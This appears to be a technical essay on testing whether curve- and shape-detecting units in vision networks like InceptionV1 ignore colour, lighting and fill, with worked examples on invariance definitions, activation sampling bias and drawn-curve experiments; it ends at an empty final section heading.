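# Do shape-detecting neurons in vision networks ignore colour, lighting and fill? Testing with controlled images

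## What a neuron in a vision network responds to, and what invariance means

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that recognises images by passing them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers in the layer before it. The detectors inside the network come from training, usually on a large collection of labelled photographs, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Many respond to simple shapes, such as a curve in one orientation, a small circle or a triangle.

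Some of these shape detectors seem to respond in much the same way whatever the shape's colour, lighting or surface pattern. *Curve Detectors*, an article on one family of them, calls its units "largely invariant to cosmetic attributes like color, brightness, and texture". If that is right, a short description such as "detects a curve that opens to the left" covers most of what the unit does. But if the unit detects only dark curves, say, or red ones, the description leaves that out, and anyone who relies on it to explain the network's behaviour will make mistakes. Experiments can settle the matter only once "invariant" is defined, because the word covers several claims, and in practice some can be true of a unit while others are false.

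### Layers, units and activations

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters, and each filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the pre-activation z:

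z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. Many networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and gives the activation a = max(0, z).

The network applies the same filter at every position in the image, so each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel. Researchers who study single detectors treat the channel as one neuron, or unit, because the same weights produce every activation in it. To summarise the unit's response to a picture of a shape as one number, they can take the activation at the shape's position or the largest activation in the map.

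Filters in the first layer work on the image's colours, and filters in each later layer work on the channels of the layer before. Pooling steps in between shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. An activation deep in the network therefore depends on a larger patch of the original image, called its receptive field, than an activation near the start. One layer of three-by-three filters covers three by three pixels, and a second such layer on top of it covers five by five. Nothing outside the receptive field affects the activation, so a test shape has to be small enough to fit inside it.

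First-layer units mostly respond to edges and to borders between contrasting colours. Units that respond to curves, circles and triangles appear a few layers later. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, has 1,056 units in its first five layers, few enough for people to look at every one.

### What can change while the shape stays the same

A cosmetic property, such as colour, lighting or fill, is one that can change while the shape stays the same. These properties differ a good deal, and a very small edge detector can illustrate several of the differences. Suppose a filter has two weights, −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right, and no bias. If the left pixel is 0.2 and the right pixel is 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the activation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

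Adding 0.1 to the brightness of both pixels leaves the activation at 0.6, because the filter computes only the difference between them. Dimming a lamp, however, multiplies the light by a factor instead of subtracting from it. Halving both pixels, from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.1 and 0.4, lowers the activation to 0.3, because it reduces the contrast (the difference between light and dark) as well as the overall level. A unit said to "ignore brightness" can therefore ignore only one of these kinds of change.

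Contrast polarity is which side of an edge is lighter. Swapping the two pixels reverses the polarity but leaves the edge in the same place and just as strong. The pre-activation becomes −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the detector does not respond. A black disc on white paper and a white disc on black paper have opposite polarity all along their boundaries.

Hue is the position of a colour on the circle that runs from red through green and blue back to red. It differs from saturation, which is the distance from grey, and from lightness. In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014) trained networks to give the same answer for altered copies of an image patch. They shifted hue by at most a tenth of the colour circle, and separately stretched and shifted saturation and lightness. The common shortcut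 of comparing a colour photograph with its greyscale copy does not isolate hue, because greyscale removes hue and saturation together. It also removes any edge between a red area and a green area of equal lightness. A unit that responds equally to both versions might still respond differently to a red curve and a blue one. Whether a property can safely be ignored depends on the task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that a network trained to ignore colour altogether could not be expected to tell black panthers from pumas.

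The direction of light matters only for solid objects or pictures of them. Moving a lamp from left to right shifts the shading across a ball, reverses the contrast polarity along some of its edges and moves its shadow. It can also look like a change of shape. *A Lighting-Invariant Point Processor for Shading* (Heal, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a matt surface lit from an unknown direction. It describes the local surface by five numbers and shows that a two-dimensional family of surfaces fits the pattern of brightness around a single image point. The image alone is therefore not always enough to tell whether the lamp moved or the surface bent, so a clean test needs a scene whose geometry the experimenter controls.

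Texture, such as fur or brickwork, puts extra edges inside the shape. Fill refers to whether a shape's interior is painted or only its boundary is drawn. It is the hardest of these properties to vary alone. A filled black disc has one edge, from white to black. Drawing only the disc's outline adds a second edge of opposite polarity a few pixels inside the first, from black back to white. It also removes most of the paint and changes the average brightness of the receptive field. An experimenter can compensate for some of these changes, for instance by adjusting the line's width or contrast, but not for all of them at once. Physiologists have tested fill most directly on cells in the monkey brain.

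### Three claims under one word

Let f(s, c) be a unit's response to a shape s with cosmetic property c. This response is an activation for a network unit and a firing rate for a brain cell. Calling the unit invariant to c may mean any of the following.

Constant response, the strict claim, requires f(s, c) = f(s, c′) for every shape s and any two values c and c′ of the cosmetic property. For example, the unit must respond equally to a filled disc and an outlined disc, and likewise for every other shape.

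A unit preserves its shape preference if it ranks the shapes in the same order when c changes, even if its responses grow or shrink. The usual test is to record f(s, c) and f(s, c′) for a set of shapes and correlate the two lists. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* applied this test to the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system. For each cell, the study correlated the firing rates for eight reference shapes at one size with the rates for the same shapes at another size, and called the result relative tolerance. Cells that were more selective among shapes also had higher relative tolerance (r = 0.55).

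A neuron's response is separable if it is the product of one factor that depends only on the shape and another that depends only on the cosmetic property, f(s, c) = g(s)h(c). Removing the fill, for example, then multiplies the response to every shape by the same number.

Four shapes are enough to show how much these claims can differ. Neurons A and B respond identically to the filled versions but very differently to the outlines.

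| | Disc | Heart | Triangle | Square | Mean | Correlation with filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, filled | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | |
| A, outlined | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 |
| B, outlined | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 | −0.97 |

Neuron A fails the test of constant response because its response to three of the four shapes halves when the shapes are drawn as outlines. Its order of preference stays the same, with the disc first, followed by the heart, triangle and square. Its response is also separable, with h = 1 for filled shapes and h = ½ for outlines.

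Neuron B has the same mean response to outlines as to filled shapes, but it responds most to the outlined square and not at all to the outlined disc. The correlation is calculated from the distances to the mean, which are 5.5, 1.5, −2.5 and −4.5 for the filled shapes and −4.5, −2.5, 1.5 and 5.5 for the outlines. Multiplying these in pairs and adding gives −57, and dividing by 59, the sum of squares of either list, gives −0.97. The order of the shapes is completely reversed, and the correlation is not exactly −1 only because the gaps between the responses differ between the two lists.

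An average response therefore cannot show invariance. B would pass a test based on the mean and A would fail, although A still distinguishes a disc from a square in the same way after the fill is removed. An experiment has to report the response to each shape, or at least a statistic that compares the two lists item by item.

The three claims run from strongest to weakest. A unit with a constant response is separable, with h equal to 1 throughout. A separable unit whose h is positive has a correlation of exactly 1, provided that it distinguishes between shapes. But a correlation of 1 does not imply that a unit is separable. If a neuron C gave 12, 8, 4 and 2 to the outlines, two more than to each filled shape, its correlation would be 1, but no single multiplier would turn one list into the other. Its response is a sum, g(s) + h(c). A correlation below 1 does not imply that the order has changed,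 either. Outline responses of 9, 2, 1 and 0 keep the order and give 0.92. With so few shapes, the order can also match by chance. Four shapes have 24 possible orders, so a unit with random responses to outlines would reproduce the right order about one time in 24. With eight shapes, it would do so about one time in 40,320.

### Why the weaker claims matter

Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need*, give a reason to take preserved preference seriously even in units that fail the strict test. They recorded 68 cells in the IT cortex of two macaques that were looking at stars, triangles and crosses in various positions, alone or together. They then simulated many populations of artificial cells, most of whose responses were the product of a bell curve for shape and a bell curve for position. They tested how well a linear classifier, which compares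 a weighted sum of the responses with a threshold, could identify which objects were present. The populations that worked well were those whose cells kept the same rank order of objects when position or surroundings changed. Response size did not need to stay constant, and constancy could even hurt performance, because cells with no sensitivity to position carried too little information about where each object was.

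The study varied position and clutter, so it doesn't provide evidence about colour or fill. Its argument partly applies to networks, because a unit in the next layer also computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. If a cosmetic property such as colour changes a whole layer's responses but not each unit's preferences, the next layer can often still recover the shape.

It is harder to establish whether the influences of shape and cosmetic property multiply or add, because sums and products rise and fall together. For two sets of 100 random numbers with a mean of 10, Ratan Murty and Arun (2018), in *Multiplicative mixing of object identity and image attributes*, found a correlation of 0.98 between the sums and the products. They showed monkeys objects that varied in size, position, rotation and viewpoint, and fitted each IT cell's responses with a product and with a sum. The product fitted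 slightly better, but only 46 of 307 cells showed a reliable difference between the two fits, and 38 of those favoured the product. For units in a deep network for object classification, the sum fitted better, though both fits improved from layer to layer. Separability in the strict sense of g(s)h(c) therefore has to be tested in a network unit against the rival formula g(s) + h(c), rather than assumed.

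In one set of 127 cells from the same experiments, those that passed the strict test were worse at distinguishing objects. Of these cells, 83 responded to both the object and its size, position, rotation or view, while 23 responded to the object alone. The 23 were only half as selective among objects as the 83, and a classifier that used them named the right object 22% of the time, against 43% for the larger group and 10% for guessing.

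### Equivariance and silence

A response that changes with colour can still change in a predictable way. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) defines invariance to a transformation t as f(t(x)) = f(x) for any image x. Equivariance is the more general condition f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), which means that when the image changes by t, the response changes by a definite rule t′. Invariance is the special case in which t′ leaves the response unchanged.

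Equivariance is easiest to see in a group of units. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) describes networks with equivariance built in. One earlier design of this kind applies each filter in several copies with rotated hues, so that recolouring a red curve blue moves the response from one copy to another. The group responds to the curve in either colour, but each unit depends strongly on hue. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) shows that ordinary training can produce something similar, with transformed copies of the same feature and symmetric weights between them. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) varied the hue of rendered objects and found that the features of several trained networks shifted in a simple pattern that different objects shared.

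Invariance in a network's final answer reveals little about any one unit. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues prove in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) that if an early stage of a network is exactly invariant, everything after it is too, but that the whole network can be invariant when no stage is. For example, a network may give red and blue cups the same label while half its units respond differently to them. *The Shape of Events* (2026) rotated the hue of input images in steps from 0° to 330° and displayed the response of every channel in the early layers of ResNet-34, a standard image classifier. Many first-layer channels changed markedly, but very few did in a version of the network trained in a way that favoured edges over colour.

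The opposite mistake is to call a silent unit invariant. A unit that gives every picture the same activation, whether 0 or 5, satisfies f(s, c) = f(s, c′) even though it doesn't distinguish between shapes. The ReLU makes this mistake easy to make because it turns every negative pre-activation into 0. If a disc produces a pre-activation of −1 when filled and −40 when outlined, the activation is 0 both times, which hides the large effect of fill. Showing invariance convincingly therefore requires both shapes that excite the unit strongly and shapes that don't, under each value of the cosmetic property. The correlation test partly guards against this mistake, because the correlation is undefined when either of the two lists is constant.

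### Scores for whole layers, and why they disagree

Many studies measure how much a whole layer changes when the image changes, rather than examining single units, and summarise the change as one number. The simplest such number is the distance between the layer's activations for the original image and for the altered one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured this distance as they altered 500 test images by increasing amounts. They pointed out that distance doesn't reflect how informative the features are, so they also measured how accurately a classifier trained on normal images recognised the altered ones.

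To account for uninformative units, Quiroga and colleagues divide one variance by another. The first is an activation's variance across transformed versions of the same image, averaged over images. The second is its variance across different images under the same transformation. A ratio of 0 means that the transformation does not change the response, and a ratio above 1 means that the transformation changes it more than the content of the image does. With fill as the transformation, the four-shape example gives 0.36 for neuron A, 1.47 for neuron B and 0.10 for neuron C. The ratio therefore separates A from B, which the mean could not do, but it still penalises A for a change of scale that does not affect its preferences. When both variances are zero, Quiroga and colleagues call the activation "dead" and assign it a ratio of 1 by convention, so that a silent unit does not count as invariant.

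An older score, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2009, divides how often a unit exceeds a threshold on transformed images by how often it does so on images in general. Quiroga and colleagues compared this score with their variance ratio on networks with increasing amounts of training on rotated, rescaled or shifted images. Such training should increase invariance, and the variance ratio reflected the increase, but the 2009 score often moved in the wrong direction. The comparison is not entirely fair to the 2009 score, because they replaced its original threshold with an approximation that takes less computation.

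Even the choice of distance measure can change which networks rank as more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks designed to be equivariant to rotation. The equivariant networks were more invariant by Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two lists of activations, but the ordinary networks were more invariant by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the lists. If a disc lost its fill and every unit in a layer halved its activation, as A did, the Euclidean distance would be large but the cosine similarity would be perfect. Kvinge and colleagues also found that untrained networks with random weights gave more invariant final outputs than trained ones, probably because those outputs hardly depended on the image.

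Scores for colour also depend on the choice of test images. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) applies a colour selectivity index to single units of CLIP, a network that learns from images and their captions. The index measures how much a unit's activation changes when the 100 image patches that activate it most are turned grey. A low value is usually taken to mean that only shape mattered. However, because the test covers only those top patches, it cannot show whether shapes that activate the unit less keep their order when colour is removed. It also doesn't test what happens when one colour is replaced with another.

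These differences help explain why published findings conflict. *Learning robust visual representations* reports that activations in networks trained to categorise objects are not robust to changes that preserve an object's identity. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a doctoral thesis, finds that deep networks learn invariances gradually, layer by layer. The thesis measures relative sensitivity, which compares the effect of a harmless transformation with that of a generic one. By this measure, a layer can be more invariant than the one before it even if its activations still change considerably whenever the image does.

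## What photographs reveal about a curve-detecting neuron

The most closely studied curve detector is unit 379 in mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1, or 3b:379 for short. It is one of a family of ten units in that layer, each of which responds most strongly to curves in a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that these units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and others, 2020) examined 3b:379 in detail, beginning with photographs from ImageNet, the labelled collection used to train InceptionV1 to classify images.

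Later work has changed our understanding of the curve-detector family, but not of its relation to colour. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Some of these directions responded to curves in orientations that no single unit covered. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped directions into blocks and found one block that stayed active for curves in every orientation. On this view, 3b:379 responds to one part of a continuous range of orientations. Both studies tested their findings by varying the orientation of drawn curves, so the case that the neuron ignores colour and lighting still starts with the photographs.

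### Sorting photographs by activation

A unit "fires" for a patch of a photograph when its activation is above zero. The pre-activation of 3b:379 averages about −200 across the collection, and the unit fires for only 11% of patches. Strong activations are very rare because frequency falls off exponentially among the positive values, so each equal increase in activation divides the number of patches by the same factor.

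Cammarata and colleagues sampled patches at random from different levels of pre-activation and laid them out in a grid. The patches with the highest values contained clear curves in the unit's preferred orientation. Those with weakly positive values contained imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. Patches near zero mostly contained straight lines or no arc, but some contained curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves that were more than 45 degrees away. The activations would not show differences among the negative values, because the ReLU sets them all to zero.

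Many studies look only at the images that activate a unit most strongly, often the top nine. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that those nine may show just one of several kinds of feature that excite the unit. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that was visible in images from the middle of the activation range but not in the strongest ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) explains that a network can even be built so that a unit's top photographs misrepresent what it usually responds to. This takes deliberate tampering, so it isn't evidence against 3b:379, but it does mean that top images aren't guaranteed to be representative. Gorton guarded against the problem by sampling images from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation.

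### Labelling photographs by hand

Interpreting a grid of images is subjective, so for a more systematic comparison Cammarata labelled more than 800 patches without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each 100-point band of activation. A patch was labelled a "curve" if it had a curve in roughly the right orientation across most of its width, and an "imperfect curve" if that curve had a significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees off, and an "unrelated" patch had no curve. The four groups were clearly separated by activation.

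Sampling a fixed number of patches from each activation band greatly over-represents strong activations, which are rare in the collection. When the researchers rescaled the bands to their true frequencies, the strong activations almost vanished from the plot, and most of the patches labelled as curves seemed to come from the range where the unit fired weakly or not at all. Labelling errors could explain much of this apparent failure to detect curves. If a labeller wrongly calls 1% of the patches that don't activate the unit curves, those mistakes make up almost 0.9% of the whole collection and could easily outnumber the clear curves that excite the unit strongly. For this reason, the article does not report how often the unit fires when a curve is present.

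The article instead reports the contribution to expected value, which is each activation multiplied by its frequency. Suppose that out of 1,000 patches, 890 give an activation of 0, 100 give 10 and the last ten give 300. The weak activations add up to 1,000 and the strong ones to 3,000, so 1% of the patches produce three quarters of the unit's total output. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together supply 55% of the expected value. The rest comes from patches with other labels, which the article attributes to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake.

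This is a reasonable measure of what the unit passes on to the next layer, but it gives no information about colour because none of the four labels records it.

### Clocks and attribution

Many of the patches that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. You can't tell from the activation alone which part of a patch caused it, so the unit might be a clock detector. The researchers checked this using attribution, which splits a unit's pre-activation into contributions from its inputs in the previous layer, each equal to the input's activation times its weight. They then used optimization to generate an image that excites the previous layer's units in proportion to those contributions. The generated images traced the curves in the photographs. In some patches that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, they also brought out faint curves that were easy to miss, particularly after staring at hundreds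 of curves and starting to see afterimages.

The check makes the clock explanation unlikely, but it is a poor test for colour. The researchers made the attribution drawings in greyscale, which is easier to read but removes hue. Attribution also goes back only one layer. If an input unit responds more strongly to a curve that is light inside than to one that is dark inside, it will contribute more for the light one, but the drawing will show a curve in both cases.

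### Why varied images suggest indifference

The strongly activating patches share a curve but differ in almost everything else. If a unit fires strongly for even one good example each of a red curve and a blue curve, neither colour is necessary, and the description "detects red curves" is wrong. *Curve Detectors* treats the variety as a hint that colour and lighting don't matter, then tests this with drawn curves.

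A hint is the right word, because sorted images answer a different question from the one that invariance poses. They show how common a colour is among the patches that make the unit fire, P(colour | fires). Invariance concerns how often the unit fires when the curve has that colour, P(fires | colour). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(colour | fires) = P(fires | colour) × P(colour) / P(fires)

A colour's share of the sorted images therefore depends on both the unit and how common that colour is in the collection. Suppose 1,000 patches all contain a curve in the preferred orientation, and 900 of the curves are light on the inside and 100 are dark. A biased unit fires for 60% of the light curves and 20% of the dark ones, while an indifferent unit fires for 60% of both.

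| | Patches | Biased unit fires for | Indifferent unit fires for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light inside | 900 | 540 | 540 |
| Dark inside | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Dark share of firing patches | | 3.6% | 10% |

Nobody could tell the biased unit from the indifferent one by looking at the images that make them fire, even though the biased unit is three times more likely to fire for a light interior than for a dark one. Both sets of images look varied, with mostly light interiors and a few dark ones. A random selection of 25 firing patches would contain, on average, about one dark interior for the biased unit and two or three for the indifferent one. A random selection of nine would contain no dark interior 72% of the time for the biased unit and 39% of the time for the indifferent one.

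The same arithmetic can make a unit appear to have a preference it lacks. If 99% of the curves in a collection were light inside, nearly all the top images for a unit whose response doesn't depend on fill would be light inside too.

Selecting only the strongest images distorts the comparison further. Suppose that a dark interior halves every activation, as the loss of fill did for neuron A in the four-shape example, and that activations are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 100 for light interiors and 50 for dark ones. The neuron fires for every patch of both kinds, so dark interiors make up 10% of the patches that make it fire. However, only 5% of the light patches and 0.25% of the dark ones produce activations above 300, so dark interiors make up about one in 180 of the images above that level. A top-nine display would almost certainly suggest that the unit does not respond to dark-inside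 curves, although it responds to all of them.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same gap in how researchers score written descriptions of units. In a common method, people look at the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the description fits, which measures P(concept | fires). In the paper's example, a unit fires for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", because every image that made the unit fire shows an animal. They then tested 18 scores on real units by randomly labelling extra images as containing the concept, which should lower the score, but P(concept | fires) didn't drop for any unit.

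"A curve in this orientation, whatever its colour" is a broad description, like "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scores that also count the images where the concept is present but the unit does not fire. One of these is intersection over union, the number of images where the concept is present and the unit fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It would catch the mistake about animals, but it barely changes with the bias in the example above. If both units fire only for curves, "curve" scores 0.56 for the biased unit and 0.60 for the unbiased one, because dark interiors are too rare to affect the total much. To see a dependence on colour, one has to compute the firing rate for each colour separately.

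### Rare combinations and properties that occur together

Computing separate firing rates requires enough photographs of each kind. Even a huge collection may contain hardly any examples of a particular combination, such as a thin green arc that is dark inside and lit from below. If a combination never occurs in the collection, the photographs can't show how the unit responds to it.

Other features appear together so regularly that their effects are hard to separate. Clocks, for example, have clear round rims with short marks at right angles to them. Curve detectors respond slightly more strongly when such perpendicular lines are present, so the rim and the marks may both contribute to 3b:379's response to a clock. Lighting causes a similar problem. Daylight comes from above and makes the top of a ball brighter than its underside, so curves in the one orientation a unit detects will have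 some patterns of shading much more often than others.

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, object to using photographs to work out what cells in the primary visual cortex compute. When image properties are correlated, they write, it is hard to tell which one a cell responded to. They accept photographs for exploring poorly understood cells and for the final test of a model, but want artificial images in between. Their objection is somewhat weaker for a network, because its weights can be inspected and attribution can rule out candidates such as clocks. It still holds for colour and lighting, which attribution did not separate from shape.

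Hansen and Gegenfurtner (2009), in *Independence of color and luminance edges in natural scenes*, measured how closely changes of colour and brightness are linked at edges in 708 calibrated photographs. Most edges combined both changes, but the strength of one barely predicted the strength of the other, and edges of pure colour were no rarer than edges of pure brightness. The brightness and red–green signals shared 0.07 bits of information, where 0 means complete independence, compared with 4.3 bits for the signals of the eye's long- and medium-wave cones. Zhou and Mel had earlier concluded that a colour edge usually comes with a brightness edge. The result does depend on the method, as the shared information rose to 0.31 bits with a simpler conversion of the cone signals. Particular pairings can also be scarce. In a sample photograph, bright red beside dark green was less common than dark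 red beside bright green.

These figures suggest that a large collection of photographs contains the examples needed to separate hue from brightness at an edge. But they cover only single edges. Whether a whole curve is filled, what it encloses and where the light comes from are properties of objects and scenes, and in photographs these may be much more closely linked than hue and brightness are at an edge.

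### What reweighting and matching can repair

Researchers can correct for an imbalance in the photographs if they have recorded it. In the example of the 1,000 curves, the ratio of dark to light is 1 to 27 among the patches where the biased unit fired and 1 to 9 among all the patches. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives one third, which equals the ratio of the two firing rates, 20% to 60%. The correction is simple, but it also requires labels for the patches where the unit did not fire.

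ImageNet's labels identify objects but not a curve's orientation, radius or interior brightness. Someone has to add those labels, and mistakes in them can bias the result. Suppose the labeller carefully checks every patch that makes the biased unit fire, with the help of attribution, but overlooks half of the 80 dark-inside curves that don't make it fire. The labels will then show 20 firings for 60 dark-inside curves, a rate of 33% instead of 20%, and the unit will look less biased than it is.

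A further correction is needed when properties tend to occur together. Suppose curves with dark interiors are more often faint. Of the 900 curves with light interiors, 600 are clear and 300 are faint, while of the 100 with dark interiors, 20 are clear and 80 are faint. A unit that ignores colour but fires for 80% of clear curves and 20% of faint ones will fire for 540 of the curves with light interiors and 32 of those with dark interiors. These rates, 60% and 32%, look like a strong preference for light interiors.

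The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes two equivalent remedies. For each interior colour, standardization computes the firing rate separately for clear and faint curves, then averages the two using the same weights for both colours. Of all 1,000 curves, 62% are clear, so the result is 0.62 × 80% + 0.38 × 20% = 57.2% for light and dark interiors alike, and the false preference disappears. Inverse probability weighting gives the same figure by weighting each patch more heavily the rarer its colour is among equally clear curves. Each of the 20 clear, dark-inside curves counts 31 times, so a few unusual photographs can change the result substantially. Matching, which compares light and dark curves of similar clarity, follows the same logic.

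All of these methods depend on three conditions that *Causal Inference* sets out for studies in which the investigator doesn't assign the treatment, which here is the colour of the interior. First, every combination has to occur, because without any clear curves with dark interiors there would be nothing to weight. Second, the labels have to cover every relevant property that differs between the light and dark curves. If the dark ones more often lie in shadow or have furry surfaces, and nobody has recorded this, the corrected rates will still mix the effects of those properties with the effect of colour, and the data alone can't rule out such unrecorded differences. Third, the comparison has to correspond to a definite change. "Dark inside" could mean black paint, a shadow or an open hole, and a unit might respond differently to each.

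The textbook calls such corrections "analytic control" and contrasts them with the "physical control" of an experiment. Physical control is easy with a network, because anyone can alter a photograph and run the network again. Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that made a curve detector fire. As its activation gradually fell, the detector for the next orientation became more active. Each photograph kept its colours and textures, so the rotation accounts for the change. Altering only the inside of a curve is harder, because the experimenter has to find the boundary first and leave it unchanged.

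### Images computed to excite the unit

Feature visualization doesn't use photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect a unit's activation. They adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat this for 2,560 steps. Alone, this tends to produce fine, meaningless patterns, so they also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step to keep only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes.

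The method helps separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. If 3b:379 responded to clocks as such, the optimized image should contain parts of a clock, but it contains a curve. Cammarata and colleagues obtained curves every time, even when they added a diversity term, which rewards images for differing from one another. This makes it unlikely that a second kind of image activates the neuron equally strongly. Olah and colleagues still allow that curve detectors may have some rare secondary trigger, and an image optimized for maximum activation does not show what causes weak activations.

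The optimized images also contain the clearest sign in this early evidence that colour matters to some extent. The two sides of the curve have bright, opposite hues. Cammarata and colleagues interpret this as a preference for a change of colour at the boundary, and Olah and colleagues report the same preference. Such a unit fails the strict test of constant response, because removing the colour difference should lower its activation. It can still pass the weaker test by ranking curves by orientation in the same way with or without the colour.

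The images do not show how large the effect is, because opposite hues would appear whether they added 1% to the activation or doubled it. One image also cannot show whether the particular hues matter, since an orange curve on blue could come from a unit that responds only to orange inside blue or from one that accepts any two contrasting hues. The vividness of the colours needs some caution too. In photographs the red, green and blue values mostly rise and fall together, and *Feature Visualization* rescales colours to remove this correlation before optimizing. This leaves the best possible image unchanged but alters the steps the optimizer takes, so it can influence which of several good images the procedure reaches.

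A preference for different colours on the two sides of a curve would also affect how 3b:379 responds to fill. A filled disc differs in colour from its background, while a thin outline has the same colour on both sides of the line. If the preference is strong, the neuron should respond less to the outline than to the filled disc, even when the curves have the same radius and orientation.

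## Testing curve detectors with drawn curves

Researchers who draw curves with a program choose each curve's orientation, radius and colour, so they know these values, which ImageNet's labels don't record. They can also draw the same curve filled and outlined to check directly whether 3b:379 responds less to the outline. Cammarata and colleagues borrowed this method from physiologists who had used drawn shapes to look for curve-detecting cells in the brain.

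### Varying orientation and curvature

Orientation and curvature had mattered most in the photographs, so Cammarata and colleagues wrote a renderer that takes these two values and draws the matching curve. They ran InceptionV1 on curves covering the range of both values and plotted each unit's activations as a heatmap. Each point represents one drawing, and its shade shows the activation. Orientation changes from left to right, and the curves become flatter towards the top.

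The curves that activated a unit most had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in its feature visualization, and produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Roughly one patch in 570,000 would reach that level if a unit fired for 11% of patches, as 3b:379 does, and its positive activations followed an exact exponential distribution. If the mean of those positive activations is m, the average over all patches is 0.11m and the standard deviation is about 0.46m, so 24 standard deviations above the average is about 11m.

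A plain arc can therefore excite a curve detector more than almost any photograph does. The unit responds without a clock, fur or scenery around the curve. This is hard to establish from photographs because the curves in them are always part of something. The figure of 24 is a maximum over shapes and does not measure the effect of colour.

The bright region of each heatmap is roughly a triangle, narrow at the top and wide at the bottom, because tighter curves contain more orientations. An arc 60 pixels long turns through 115 degrees if its radius is 30 pixels, 57 degrees if its radius is 60 and 14 degrees if its radius is 240. A tight curve can be rotated further than a nearly straight one before it no longer contains the unit's preferred orientation. The apparent sharpness of a unit's tuning depends on the radius of the test curves, so a comparison between two colours has to use the same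 radii for both.

Thin streaks in the triangles mark places where a tiny change in orientation or curvature changed the activation sharply, sometimes by several standard deviations, although a person could barely see the difference between the drawings. Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors fragile and report the same problem in second-layer edge detectors. They suspect that changes to individual pixels could disturb the units even more.

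If a barely visible rotation can move an activation by three standard deviations, a difference that large between the activations for one red curve and one blue curve is poor evidence that colour matters. Testing for colour therefore requires many curves in each colour and an estimate of how much the activation varies when the colour stays the same.

### Curves, corners and straight edges

Curve detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. They even respond weakly to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. So 3b:379 may respond to any line with the right orientation, and to curves only because they contain such a line.

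Cammarata and colleagues replaced the arcs with angles, each made of two straight arms that meet at a corner. The heatmap for these drawings showed two lines of activation, one for each arm, because the unit fired when either arm lay along the tangent of its preferred curve. Activation was strongest where the two lines met, since there the whole angle came closest to that curve. Angles that faced the other way produced weaker activations elsewhere on the heatmap.

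They then drew shapes that changed step by step from a sharp corner to a smooth arc. The strongest activation rose with every step, and the gap between the two lines gradually filled in to form the triangle. A well-placed straight line is therefore enough for a partial response, but rounder shapes produce a stronger one. "Detects curves" is an accurate description if understood as a matter of degree.

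The series is persuasive because it changes only the shape's roundness, in several steps, and shows the response at each step. A similar series for fill might thicken an outline in stages until it filled the shape.

### What the colour and fill variants show

Cammarata and colleagues give much less detail about the cosmetic properties. They write that they can also test fill and colour. They say photographs suggest that curve detectors are invariant to properties such as lighting and colour, and that "we can confirm this with synthetic stimuli." The article's text gives no activations or correlations for these variants and does not list the colours. The evidence for the claim is in plots that readers have to compare by eye.

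These plots can rule out a strong dependence on a property such as colour. If a detector responded only to black curves, its triangle would disappear when the curves were red. The plots are much less useful for showing whether a detector keeps the same response strength or only the same shape preference. A unit that responded half as strongly to outlines as to filled shapes would still produce a triangle in the same place, and if each plot had its own scale, the two triangles could look identical. The plots could also miss the modest extra response to contrasting hues that the feature visualizations suggest.

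The test also doesn't fully match the conclusion, because the drawings varied in fill and colour, while the reported result is about lighting and colour. Changing the colours of a flat drawing can imitate a change in brightness but not a change in the direction of light. Elsewhere, Cammarata and colleagues add texture to the properties the detectors largely ignore and call the drawn stimuli the most compelling evidence for this, although they mention no textures when describing the drawings. The drawn curves are therefore direct evidence about colour and fill, though no numbers are given for either, and only indirect evidence about lighting and texture.

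### A fuller test

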